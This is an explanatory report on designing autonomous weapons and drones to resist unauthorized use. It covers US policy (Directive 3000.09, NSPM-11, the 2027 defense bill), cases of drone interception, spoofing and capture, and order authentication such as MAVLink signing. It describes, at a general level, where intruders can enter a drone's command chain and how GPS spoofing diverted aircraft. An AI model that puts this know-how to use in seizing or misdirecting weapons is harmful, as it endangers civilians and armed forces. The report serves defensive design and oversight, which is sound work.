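# How autonomous weapons are designed to resist unauthorized use

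## What unauthorized use means and what United States policy requires

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Examples include drones that circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar and then dive on it, and ship-defence guns in automatic mode. Armed forces value such weapons because they keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to the operator, and because one person can direct many at once. The same qualities make it worse to lose control of one. An intruder who takes over a remotely piloted drone has to keep steering it, but may need only a single false order to send an autonomous weapon after targets of their choosing.

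Designers guard against unauthorized use with codes that prove an order genuine, hardware that resists tampering, limits on where and for how long a weapon works, and fuzes that keep the warhead safe until launch. The United States policy behind these measures is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (the Directive). Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved its successor, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023.

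The Directive's glossary defines autonomous weapons and a second category, semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though it may still track and identify targets, choose when to fire and home in by itself. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. An operator can therefore use a semi-autonomous weapon to attack that formation, but needs an autonomous one to attack any tank of that model in a given valley. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning that the operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

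People who work on the subject still dispute these terms. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The dispute matters a good deal for who has to approve a weapon, but less for protecting it against intruders, because the Department sets the same basic security requirements for both categories.

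### Commandeering, malfunction and mistake

Commandeering is the use or redirection of a weapon by a person or system that is not entitled to command it. Examples include a hacker sending a drone to a new target, a fighter picking up and firing an enemy munition, a soldier launching a weapon without authority, and software issuing an order that no commander authorized it to give. As the last two examples show, the unauthorized person or system may belong to the force that owns the weapon.

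A malfunction occurs when a fault, such as a failed sensor or a coding error, makes a weapon depart from what its designers intended, without anyone usurping control. In mistaken use, the weapon works and the order comes from someone entitled to give it, but the order is based on a false belief. Such an order can be lawful because the law of war generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decide.

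A 2026 strike in Iran may have been a targeting error that involved no unauthorized access. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a missile attack that hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed outdated information in the Maven Smart System, a program that identifies targets. The school was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound but had been separate since 2016 at the latest. If he is right, codes and tamper-proof casings would not have prevented the strike, because nobody had broken in.

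The Directive classifies these events differently. Its glossary defines "failure" as a loss of intended functionality. The causes it lists include human error, software coding errors, enemy cyber-attacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, and spoofing (sending false signals, usually for satellite navigation, that a receiver accepts as real), so a hostile takeover and a programmer's mistake both count as failures. An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. An intruder who turns a drone on friendly troops causes an unintended engagement, but one who captures the drone by landing it on his own side of the front does not, because he has used no force.

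The glossary does not define "unauthorized parties", although the phrase appears throughout the text. Whoever writes the requirement for a particular weapon therefore has to define the phrase by listing who may command the weapon, through which systems, and for which purposes.

### The path of an order through an armed drone

Suppose a commander orders a drone strike on a radar site. An operator at a ground station, often using planning software, turns the order into a mission with coordinates, a target type and a time window. The command link, a radio, satellite or cable connection, carries the mission to the drone. The drone's flight computer checks the mission, stores it and steers by it. At the target, the flight computer signals the fuze, the device that controls when the warhead can explode and sets it off. The people, software and links along this route form the command chain.

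An intruder could enter at every stage, by quite different means:

- **The commander.** Somebody impersonates a superior officer or feeds the headquarters false reports. The machines further along never see anything wrong.
- **The ground station.** An intruder who seizes the station, steals an operator's login or plants malicious software there gives orders with the operator's authority.
- **The command link.** An attacker within range of the signal may try to forge an order or replay an old one. Jamming the link is easier, but it blocks the owner's orders without putting the weapon at the attacker's disposal.
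- **The flight computer.** A supplier, a maintenance worker or someone who has captured the drone may alter its software. Spoofed navigation signals also act here. The drone then goes on obeying its genuine order and flies to the wrong place.
- **The fuze and warhead.** Whoever physically holds the weapon may try to set it off or reuse the explosive. At that point only what the designers built into the weapon itself stands in the way.

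A key is a secret number that lets its holder encrypt messages or prove that they are genuine. Message authentication uses a key to check that a message came from a key holder and that nobody altered it on the way. The sender and receiver usually hold the same key, so a thief who extracts it from one captured weapon can forge orders to every other weapon that shares it. A digital signature avoids this because the sender signs with a private key and the weapon verifies the signature with a public key, which cannot produce signatures. Firmware is the stored software that runs a device's basic functions, and an intruder who replaces it may be able to switch off these checks.

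A valid code proves that a key holder sent an order, but not that a commander meant it. If an intruder controls a ground station, the station will attach valid codes to whatever orders the intruder enters. Protection at one stage does little against an intrusion at an earlier stage, so designers combine several kinds of protection.

### What the Directive requires

The two editions differ in ways that bear directly on unauthorized use.

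| Matter | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile outsiders | "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
| Protections by name | Safeties, anti-tamper mechanisms, information assurance | System safety, anti-tamper mechanisms, cybersecurity |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
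| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not choose new targets | No equivalent rule |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon performs | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it performs |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

The newer phrase about unauthorized parties is wider. Control is lost when somebody else has the weapon, but a person can interfere with a weapon without having it, for instance by spoofing its navigation or corrupting the data it relies on. The 2023 edition is narrower in its robustness requirement, however. In 2012 the Department also required weapons robust enough to minimize failures that could lead to loss of control to unauthorized parties. The corresponding 2023 clause mentions only "failures", and the glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements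 to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". On a strict reading, the clause on interference covers a drone that an enemy captures intact and takes apart, but the clause on robustness does not.

The clause on interference covers both hardware and software. Designers must provide "appropriate" system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, in proportion to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference. System safety is the engineering discipline of finding and reducing hazards, and the Directive cites Military Standard 882E for it. Cybersecurity follows Department of Defense Instruction 8500.01. Anti-tamper measures prevent someone who physically holds a system from extracting or altering its contents, or at least delay them, and are covered by a separate directive, 5200.47E.

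The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation because the Directive contains no figure for how long a casing must resist an attacker or how often a forged order may succeed. It makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and for overseeing concrete, testable requirements for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. Designers therefore have to justify the level of protection by the consequences of unauthorized use. A small munition with a range of a few kilometres and a long-range drone with a large warhead can both comply even if their defences are very different.

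The Department's testers must also put hardware and software through repeated cyber tests, and a weapon that uses AI must withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". After fielding, the military service that owns the weapon must monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests, so that it continues to "resist interference by unauthorized parties". In 2012 the Department tied retesting to changes in the system itself. Adding the surroundings makes sense because threats can improve while the weapon stays the same.

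Before fielding, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This helps against malfunction, but an intruder could also try to exploit a fast update channel. The Directive does not mention this tension, so the designer is responsible for protecting the update channel at least as well as the command link.

United States policy requires an autonomous weapon to complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. The rule is meant to hold the weapon to its commander's intention, but it can also limit what an intruder achieves, provided that the weapon enforces the limits itself and the intruder cannot rewrite them. In that case, termination is the safer response because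 it requires no reply. A request for operator input needs a working link, and if an intruder controls the link or the ground station, the answer will come from the intruder.

The 2012 edition also required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorized human operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition omits this sentence. Its definitions partly cover the same case, since a weapon designed to select new targets when its link fails is an autonomous weapon and is subject to the rules for autonomous weapons. But the current edition has no explicit instruction on what a semi-autonomous drone should do when communications degrade or fail.

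The Directive names anti-tamper mechanisms, cybersecurity, system safety and clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate functions. It does not mention many familiar safeguards, including geofences, which are limits on where a vehicle may fly or fire that its own systems enforce, and cryptographic arming, in which a weapon arms only after it has internally verified a coded authorization. It also prescribes no particular method for authenticating orders. A geofence is one way to meet the Directive's requirement for a geographic limit, and a small fuel supply or a seeker that sees only a narrow area might be others. Cryptographic arming is one way to provide "appropriate" cybersecurity and system safety. An evaluator therefore cannot fault a weapon under the Directive merely for lacking a geofence or cryptographic arming, and has to ask whether the alternative works as well.

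The Directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, or autonomous cyberspace capabilities. It therefore does not cover an unarmed reconnaissance drone that an enemy takes over, even if another version of the same airframe carries a warhead.

### Senior review and its waiver

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

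At the first review, reviewers verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the limits on time and area are in place, that anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures minimize failures, and that there are plans to test the weapon against possible adversary actions. Testing must be rigorous enough for the consequences of an unintended engagement or unauthorized interference. At the second review, they check that the protections exist and that the tests took place. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

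Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this process, as are operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against materiel targets such as incoming missiles, and autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. Exempt weapons skip review by senior officials but must still meet the design requirements. A semi-autonomous drone, for example, needs anti-tamper protection and cybersecurity just as an autonomous one does, but its developers use the ordinary acquisition process to show that it has them.

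A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those already approved. The last condition matters for security because a version built for use against an enemy much better at electronic attack could need a new review even if its targets are the same.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review and the paragraph that requires it. The paragraph on anti-tamper mechanisms, cybersecurity and system safety remains formally binding, but people outside the program no longer check that anyone has complied. Legal review is also still required. In 2012 the Department expressly excluded it from any waiver of the senior review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exclusion, but it does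 not affect a separate paragraph that requires the military services to have every such weapon reviewed for legality.

### NSPM-11 and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the 2023 edition of the Directive and ordered a review every year after that. ("Department of War" is a secondary name for the Department of Defense under an executive order of September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) explains.) The deadline passed on 3 September, and no public report of a new edition had appeared by late November. The Department may have finished one without announcing it, but designers and evaluators have to work from the 2023 edition until a newer text is public.

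Under the heading of assurance, the White House memorandum instructs agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that can shut a system off remotely or push a silent software update would hold the kind of power the memorandum rules out, whatever its intentions. The instruction covers AI systems on which the armed forces depend and is not specific to weapons. If the Department carries it into the Directive, designers will have to protect a weapon against both its manufacturer and the enemy.

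The memorandum also requires that AI systems respect the chain of command, which it defines as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority toward a lawful objective. Under that definition, software can carry an order but has no authority of its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with external regulators. If the update follows the memorandum, it is likely to be firmer about who is accountable for a weapon than about external oversight.

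### The 2027 defense bill

Congress may settle some of these questions by law. The National Defense Authorization Act sets defense policy each year, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 contains a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the 2023 review process into statute and keep the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would go beyond the Directive by spelling out what a weapon needs to meet that standard:

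- supervision by human operators, with adequate monitoring data
- a method of intervening in an engagement or terminating it
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The draft would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and it would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would be responsible for confirming that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

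No provision in the Arms Control Association's account mentions commandeering by name, but two are relevant to it. Records of target selection would help investigators distinguish a takeover from a malfunction or a mistake, since the three can look identical from a distance. Manual control lets an operator rescue a weapon that has gone wrong, but it is also the function an intruder would most want, so it protects against commandeering only if the weapon can distinguish the operator from the intruder.

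A statute would also be harder to undo than a directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that Senator Mark Kelly's provision, which became part of this framework, would "effectively override" the update that the President ordered if the provision survives. That may overstate the conflict, because the Department could still rewrite the Directive as long as the new version met the law's requirements.

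The House version instead directs the Pentagon to update its own policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The House passed it on 22 July, largely along party lines, according to Picon's *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* (2026). Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate had failed 50–46, MeriTalk reported, with Democrats objecting to military action against Iran and to the bill's overall cost.

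In late November, House and Senate negotiators were still working on a common text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Democrats had by then won control of both chambers for the next Congress, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran. If the current Congress ends in January without a final bill, the Senate framework lapses. The rules on unauthorized use would then remain Department policy, which the Department can rewrite or waive on its own authority.

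## What past interceptions and captures of drones show

Most public cases of interference with military drones involve aircraft that a pilot flew by radio or that followed a programmed route, not weapons that choose their own targets. These cases still show which parts of the command chain intruders have reached and what they gained, from seeing the drone's video to possessing the aircraft. The evidence is uneven because both sides in a conflict have reasons to exaggerate some incidents and keep quiet about others.

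### Predator video in Iraq

The Predator is an American remotely piloted aircraft that carries cameras and can carry missiles. In July 2009, US forces found intercepted Predator video on the laptop of a captured militant in Iraq. Iranian-backed fighters had used $26 off-the-shelf software to watch live feeds, which some of the aircraft sent over an unprotected link. The Wall Street Journal made the practice public that December, in a story excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009).

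As far as anyone has shown, the fighters only watched the video. The Daily Beast (2009) reported no evidence that they had controlled the drones or interfered with their flights. P. W. Singer, who studies robotic warfare, told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that this was "listening in" rather than "hacking in". The interception itself is well established. US forces had the files, officials confirmed the practice, and James Clapper, then undersecretary of defense for intelligence, concluded in a review that it revealed a flaw in the fleet's security.

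The video was not encrypted. According to The Daily Beast, the US government had known about the weakness since the 1990s but assumed that local adversaries would not know how to exploit it. *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones* (Willison, 2009) quotes the Journal's story, which adds that a fix would have caused delays and raised the Predator's price, and that some officials feared encryption would slow the sharing of urgent data with allies. A designer who leaves a link open because the expected enemy is unsophisticated is relying on that staying true for as long as the aircraft is in service.

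### Malware at Creech Air Force Base

In September 2011, the military's security software detected malware on computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where pilots flew Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan and elsewhere. Danger Room's *Computer Virus Hits U.S. Drone Fleet*, which broke the story, cited sources who said that the virus kept coming back after technicians wiped it and that security specialists did not know whether anyone had introduced it on purpose.

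The Air Force replied with a statement, reproduced in Dark Reading's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011), describing a program that steals login credentials, found on portable hard drives it had approved for moving information between systems. Officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the infected computers were part of the ground control system that supports drone flights but were separate from the flight controls.

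That malware infected the base is beyond dispute. That it did no harm rests on the Air Force's word, and accounts conflict on two points:

- **Who noticed it.** The official statement credits the 24th Air Force, the service's network defenders, with detecting the malware and alerting the base. According to Shachtman (2011), in *Get Hacked, Don’t Tell*, officials at Creech kept the infection to themselves for two weeks and the defenders learned of it from the press.
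- **What it did.** The first reports described a program that recorded pilots' keystrokes, which the Air Force denied. Two weeks after the denial, F. E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator Drone Virus* (2011) still described the virus as logging every keystroke.

Nobody has shown that an intruder gained anything from the infection. The weak safeguard was control over removable media. The military already knew about this risk, and the commander of US Strategic Command had suspended the use of memory sticks in 2008. According to the Air Force, the separation between the infected computers and the flight controls held. Without that separation, a thief with stolen credentials could have entered orders at the ground station that the aircraft would have accepted as genuine.

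### Iran's capture of the RQ-170

In early December 2011, Iran announced that it had an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy, unarmed reconnaissance drone that the US Air Force operated for the CIA. Iran's first accounts were inconsistent. In some initial reports, Iranian forces had shot the drone down, while a military official told the Fars news agency that an electronic warfare unit had taken control of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011). The Pentagon said only that a drone was missing after operators lost control of it over western Afghanistan. Unnamed US officials told reporters that it had malfunctioned and come down in Iran, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time.

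The claim of spoofing comes from an unnamed Iranian engineer in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iran cut the drone's link to its operators, then used false satellite signals to make it land in Iran as though it were reaching its base in Afghanistan. A senior US official told Fox News that this was "ludicrous". The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* cites US specialists who thought spoofing was possible in principle but doubted that Iran had the skill.

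There are technical reasons to doubt Iran's claim that it captured the RQ-170 by forging GPS signals. American aeronautical engineers noted that the drone relies mainly on inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's own motion and needs no outside signal. It should also have been using encrypted military GPS, which is very hard to forge. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, call the Iranian claims "highly questionable" for that reason, though they record a conjecture that the drone might have been programmed to fall back on civilian signals if it lost the military ones. The malfunction account is also incomplete, because officials could not explain how Iran obtained an aircraft with only minor damage.

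Iran certainly obtained the airframe, but how it did so is uncertain. If the engineer was right, the drone lacked a safe way to behave after losing its link and its trusted navigation, whereas if the officials were right, it lacked a way to keep whoever found it from obtaining an intact aircraft. Iranian lawmakers claimed to be close to breaking the drone's "secret code", and Iran later built drones modelled on it. Whatever brought the drone down, designers have to plan for an enemy obtaining the hardware.

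### The University of Texas spoofing tests

After Iran's claim, a team led by Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin tested whether false satellite signals could take over a drone in flight. They ran the test on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. They used a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 unmanned helicopter about five feet long, of a type that police use. It estimated its position by combining data from a civilian GPS receiver, an altimeter, a magnetometer and motion sensors.

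The ground controller ordered the helicopter to hover some 50 or 60 feet up. From a hilltop 620 metres away, the team sent counterfeit signals that made the helicopter's navigation system register a climb, and the flight computer compensated by diving. A safety pilot took over when the helicopter was about ten feet above the ground, Humphreys told a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee the next month. In this and other tests, the team gained short-term control in three dimensions without breaking into the command link or altering any software. The helicopter was still following a genuine order to hover, but its position data was false.

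The receiver had a standard protection that discards any satellite signal inconsistent with the rest. It failed because the counterfeit signals were all consistent with one another.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* called the result the first known unequivocal demonstration that a takeover by GPS spoofing is feasible, and said that the RQ-170 case had not proved it. Shepard and colleagues found it easy to make the helicopter crash but hard to steer it precisely, because the spoofer must know the aircraft's true position from moment to moment and anticipate how its autopilot will react. The later journal article *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns and colleagues, 2014) likewise claims only "rudimentary control", which ended in navigation errors from which the aircraft could not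 recover.

Critics also questioned how normal the test conditions were. Shepard and colleagues wrote that the helicopter was in its "as sold" configuration. Rees (2012), in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, reports that the manufacturer supplied all its aircraft with a mode for flying without GPS, which was off because the purpose was to test an aircraft that relied on GPS. In GPS World's *Letter to the Editor*, the navigation engineer James Farrell concluded that "the sky is not falling". He wrote that the helicopter took its altitude from a pressure sensor but let GPS readings of vertical speed influence the estimate. An operator could have disabled that influence with a command from the ground.

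These objections limit what the result shows but do not overturn it. The helicopter carried a pressure altimeter that did not depend on GPS, but according to the manufacturer's chief scientist, the system did not automatically check whether its sources disagreed. A check that rejected GPS when the altimeter contradicted it might have stopped the dive.

The tests are also limited as evidence about armed drones, because the team forged only civilian signals. Humphreys estimated in 2012 that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build a comparable device from scratch in a year. He thought advanced states could easily build one, but terrorist groups without specialist training probably could not. Programmable radios were already making the task easier, so his estimate is now a poor guide to who could do it.

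His team also proposed a laboratory test, which is relevant because the Directive's word "appropriate" is vague. An evaluator would subject a navigation system to four standard attacks, and the system would pass only if it was unaffected by each attack or detected it. Detection helps only if the aircraft has another way to navigate.

### Attack drones sent off course

Diverting drones has gone from an experiment to a routine defence in the war in Ukraine. In November 2024 Le Monde reported that Ukraine was feeding false satellite positions to Shaheds, long-range Russian drones that explode on their targets, and sending some back into Russia and Belarus. Litnarovych writes in *Ukraine Sends Shahed Drones Back to Russia and Belarus Using Spoofing Technology* that the report came from a source close to Ukrainian military intelligence.

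Evidence from outside Ukraine's armed forces suggests that electronic warfare is diverting Russian drones. The monitoring group Hajun counted 38 Russian drones entering Belarus on the night of 24–25 November, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. The same article cites an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that 45 percent of the drones were being "lost" to electronic warfare, up from 22 percent in October. "Lost" covers any drone that went astray, so the figure does not measure how many the Ukrainians steered to a chosen place.

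Electronic warfare operators seem to have only loose control over the drones they divert. An analyst told Euronews (2024) that operators tend to nudge a Shahed off its route gradually, which may be why so many ended up in Belarus rather than back in Russia. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) reported that spoofing was tricking some of them into landing. Maksym Skoretsky, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's land forces, warned in Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* that diverted weapons "still fall and hit something". An intact drone that comes down in the wrong place does more damage than the debris of one shot down by air defences.

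A drone diverted from its course can harm neutral or friendly countries, as Ukraine's own drones have shown. On 23 March 2026 a Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania, and two days later others came down in Latvia and on a power plant chimney in Estonia. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, gives Russian electronic warfare as the likely cause. The drones were probably heading for Russian oil terminals and ports. In May another struck an empty oil tank in Latvia, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). The Associated Press' *Stray Ukrainian drones over Europe as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) found no recent deaths or injuries, but residents of Vilnius had sheltered in underground car parks.

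Sources disagree on whether Russia aims these drones or only pushes them away. Naharnet's *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* reports that Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, says Russia is redirecting them "deliberately". The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, treats the incursions as a by-product of Russian air defence and notes that few of the hundreds of drones launched have strayed. The sites hit so far do not seem carefully chosen, which favours the foundation's view, but Russia could hit similar sites if it redirected drones deliberately without aiming them precisely.

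The missing safeguard is navigation that can detect false signals and continue without them. It may have been left out partly to save money. In The Independent's *How Ukraine and Russia’s drone war spread into Europe*, the Ukrainian analyst Mykola Bielieskov says that Ukraine's drones are not all protected in the same way, and that the decoys it sends to overload Russian defences are among the more vulnerable.

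Diversion would matter more for an autonomous weapon than for a drone aimed at fixed coordinates, which hits whatever is where it comes down. An autonomous drone ordered to attack any tank in a given valley could, if spoofed, search the wrong valley and attack the tanks it found there. The intruder would have influenced its choice of target without forging an order.

### Intercepted feeds and seized controls

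Video interception has continued long after the Predator affair. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a recording from a small Ukrainian attack drone whose pilot flew it using its camera feed. Russian forces reportedly intercepted the signal, and a Telegram channel published it. News.ru's *Российский оператор взломал украинский дрон* ("Russian operator hacked a Ukrainian drone") quotes a war correspondent who describes only a soldier seeing through the drone's camera, so his account supports an interception and not a takeover.

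Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Belarus's cell towers to bomb Ukrainian power plants* reports that hackers watched the flight paths, missions and internal chats of Russian drone operators from at least mid-2025 to February 2026. They passed what they saw to Ukraine's forces, which used it to intercept drones, but they could not control the aircraft. The account comes from the side that benefited, although it includes screenshots from the operators' computers. The breach resembles the danger at Creech, since the intruders got in through the people and computers around the drone.

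Reports of captors taking control of a drone are rarer. Ukrinform's *SOF unit seizes Russian recon drone in Chernihiv region* reports a claim by Ukraine's Special Operations Forces that their electronic warfare operators took control of a Takhion, a Russian reconnaissance drone, and landed it in good condition. An intact landing is consistent with that claim, but the unit's word is the only evidence for it. It is also unclear which safeguard failed. If the operators forged commands, that would point to weak message authentication on the command link. False navigation signals would have worked even if the drone's commands were perfectly protected.

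Many apparent drone takeovers are disruptions. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian soldiers neutralize Russian Molniya-2 drone using electronic warfare systems* describes a Russian drone that lost control and failed its mission. Specialists then disarmed it and took it away for study, so the Ukrainians gained the hardware but never flew the drone.

### Captured drones in enemy service

Enemies have gained more lasting use of drones by physically capturing them than by any radio attack in the public record. The Vampire is a Ukrainian heavy bomber drone that carries up to 15 kilograms. Militarnyi's *Russians Become Dependent on Repairing Captured Ukrainian VAMPIRE Bomber Drones* reports that Russian forces repair the ones they capture because Russian industry has not produced an equivalent. UNITED24 Media writes that Russian workshops reportedly change the software, restore the navigation and control channels,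 and print replacement parts.

Ukrainian and Russian sources agree that captured drones are being reused. Russian state media reported in May 2026 that captured drones were carrying supplies to the front in the Sumy region, and Russian troops claim that more than 20 are in use near Kherson. These drones lack a safeguard that would make them unusable to whoever finds them.

Russian forces captured and dismantled a Hornet, an American-made strike drone that uses AI, but did not obtain the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. The drone may have had a safeguard that protected its software, but one case does not show that such a safeguard would work every time.

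### Whether anyone has turned an armed drone on its owner

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an intruder remotely seizing an armed military drone and making it fire on the force that owned it. Such a case could still be recorded in classified files, or in Ukrainian or Russian reports that the English-language press has not covered.

The diverted Shaheds come closest to a weapon being remotely turned against its owner. A Shahed is itself the munition, so one that flies back and explodes in Russia harms the side that launched it. But the published accounts describe Ukraine driving these drones off course, not sending them to targets it chose. Russian crews may well use captured Vampires to bomb Ukrainian troops, but they gain control by rebuilding each drone on the ground, which gives them no control over the rest of the fleet.

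Their absence from the record is only modestly reassuring. Jamming a drone or bringing it down is usually enough for a defender, and an army that could do more would want to keep that secret. The Texas tests suggest another reason, that steering a hijacked aircraft takes constant effort and precise tracking. This difficulty would not protect an autonomous weapon, because it steers itself.

### Four classes of adversary

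Published lists of threats tend to sort them by technique. Technology and Society names five: attacks on embedded systems, malicious software, wireless hacking, GPS spoofing and jamming. Sorting adversaries by the access they already have is more useful for writing requirements, because that access determines which safeguards are left to stop them. It also covers people with valid authority, who don't need to hack anything and are missing from the list of techniques.

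None of the cases above clearly involves someone misusing their own access. The malware at Creech comes closest because it was of a type that steals credentials, and anyone using stolen credentials would have looked like a legitimate operator, though no public evidence shows that this happened. Requirements should still cover this class of adversary, because checking that an order is genuine does not stop people or software that misuse their own access. One adversary can also fall into several classes. Iran held the RQ-170's hardware and, if its engineer's account is true, had already gained access to the drone's radio signals.

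| Adversary's access | Recorded cases | What the intruder gained | How firmly established | Safeguard missing or in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the hardware | RQ-170; Vampire; Hornet | The airframe; in the Vampire's case, a working aircraft | Possession of the RQ-170 is certain; the number of Vampires in use is a Russian claim | Protection that makes a captured drone useless to its finder |
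| Reaches the link, including satellite navigation signals | Predator video; Texas tests; Shaheds; stray Ukrainian drones; Takhion | Video, a diverted flight or, by one claim, a controlled landing | Predator and Texas firm; diversions well supported but intent disputed; Takhion rests on one side's word | Encrypted video, navigation that cross-checks its sources, authenticated orders |
| Reaches the software supply, including updates and maintenance drives | Creech | Nothing known | Infection certain; lack of harm rests on the Air Force's account | Control of removable media |
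| Holds valid authority | No confirmed drone case | Potentially, everything that the authority allows | Not applicable | Limits enforced inside the weapon; a second person's consent |

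## Authenticating orders and managing keys

Encryption would have kept the fighters in Iraq from watching Predator video, but it does not by itself prevent an attacker from sending a false order. Many ciphers combine the message, bit by bit, with a stream of secret bits. If an attacker flips one bit of the encrypted message in transit, the same bit flips in the order that the drone decrypts. An attacker who knows where the coordinates are in the message can therefore change them without learning the key.

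Message authentication lets a drone reject forged or altered orders. The sender runs the message and a secret key through a mathematical function that produces a short string of bits, called the tag, and sends the tag with the message. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key cannot work out the tag for a new or altered order.

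An attacker can still record a genuine order and retransmit it later, and its tag will be valid because the message has not changed. Designers prevent such replays by including a number that never repeats in the part of the message that the tag covers. If the number is a counter, the drone rejects any value it has already passed, so both ends must store the count where a power cut won't erase it. If it is a time stamp, the drone rejects messages that are too old, so the clocks at both ends must be roughly synchronized.

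*MAVSec*, a 2019 proposal for protecting a widely used drone protocol, describes two flawed early attempts to secure small drones. One encrypted messages but did not authenticate them, so an attacker could still forge orders. The other sent its secret key unprotected from the ground station to the drone when the connection began, so an eavesdropper could pick it up.

### Message signing in MAVLink 2

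The two main open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, use the MAVLink protocol to exchange orders and flight data with a ground station. The protocol's first version had no authentication or encryption, so anyone who could transmit on the right frequency could inject commands, according to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026). Version 2 added optional message signing.

A signed message carries 13 extra bytes: one that identifies the link, six for a time stamp and six for the tag. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* gives the formula, in which the plus signs mean that the sender joins the parts end to end:

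tag = first 48 bits of SHA-256 (key + header + contents + checksum + link number + time stamp)

SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns any input into 256 bits that nobody can predict without knowing the whole input. The key is 32 bytes long. The header names the sender, so changing the sender invalidates the tag, as does changing the contents or the time.

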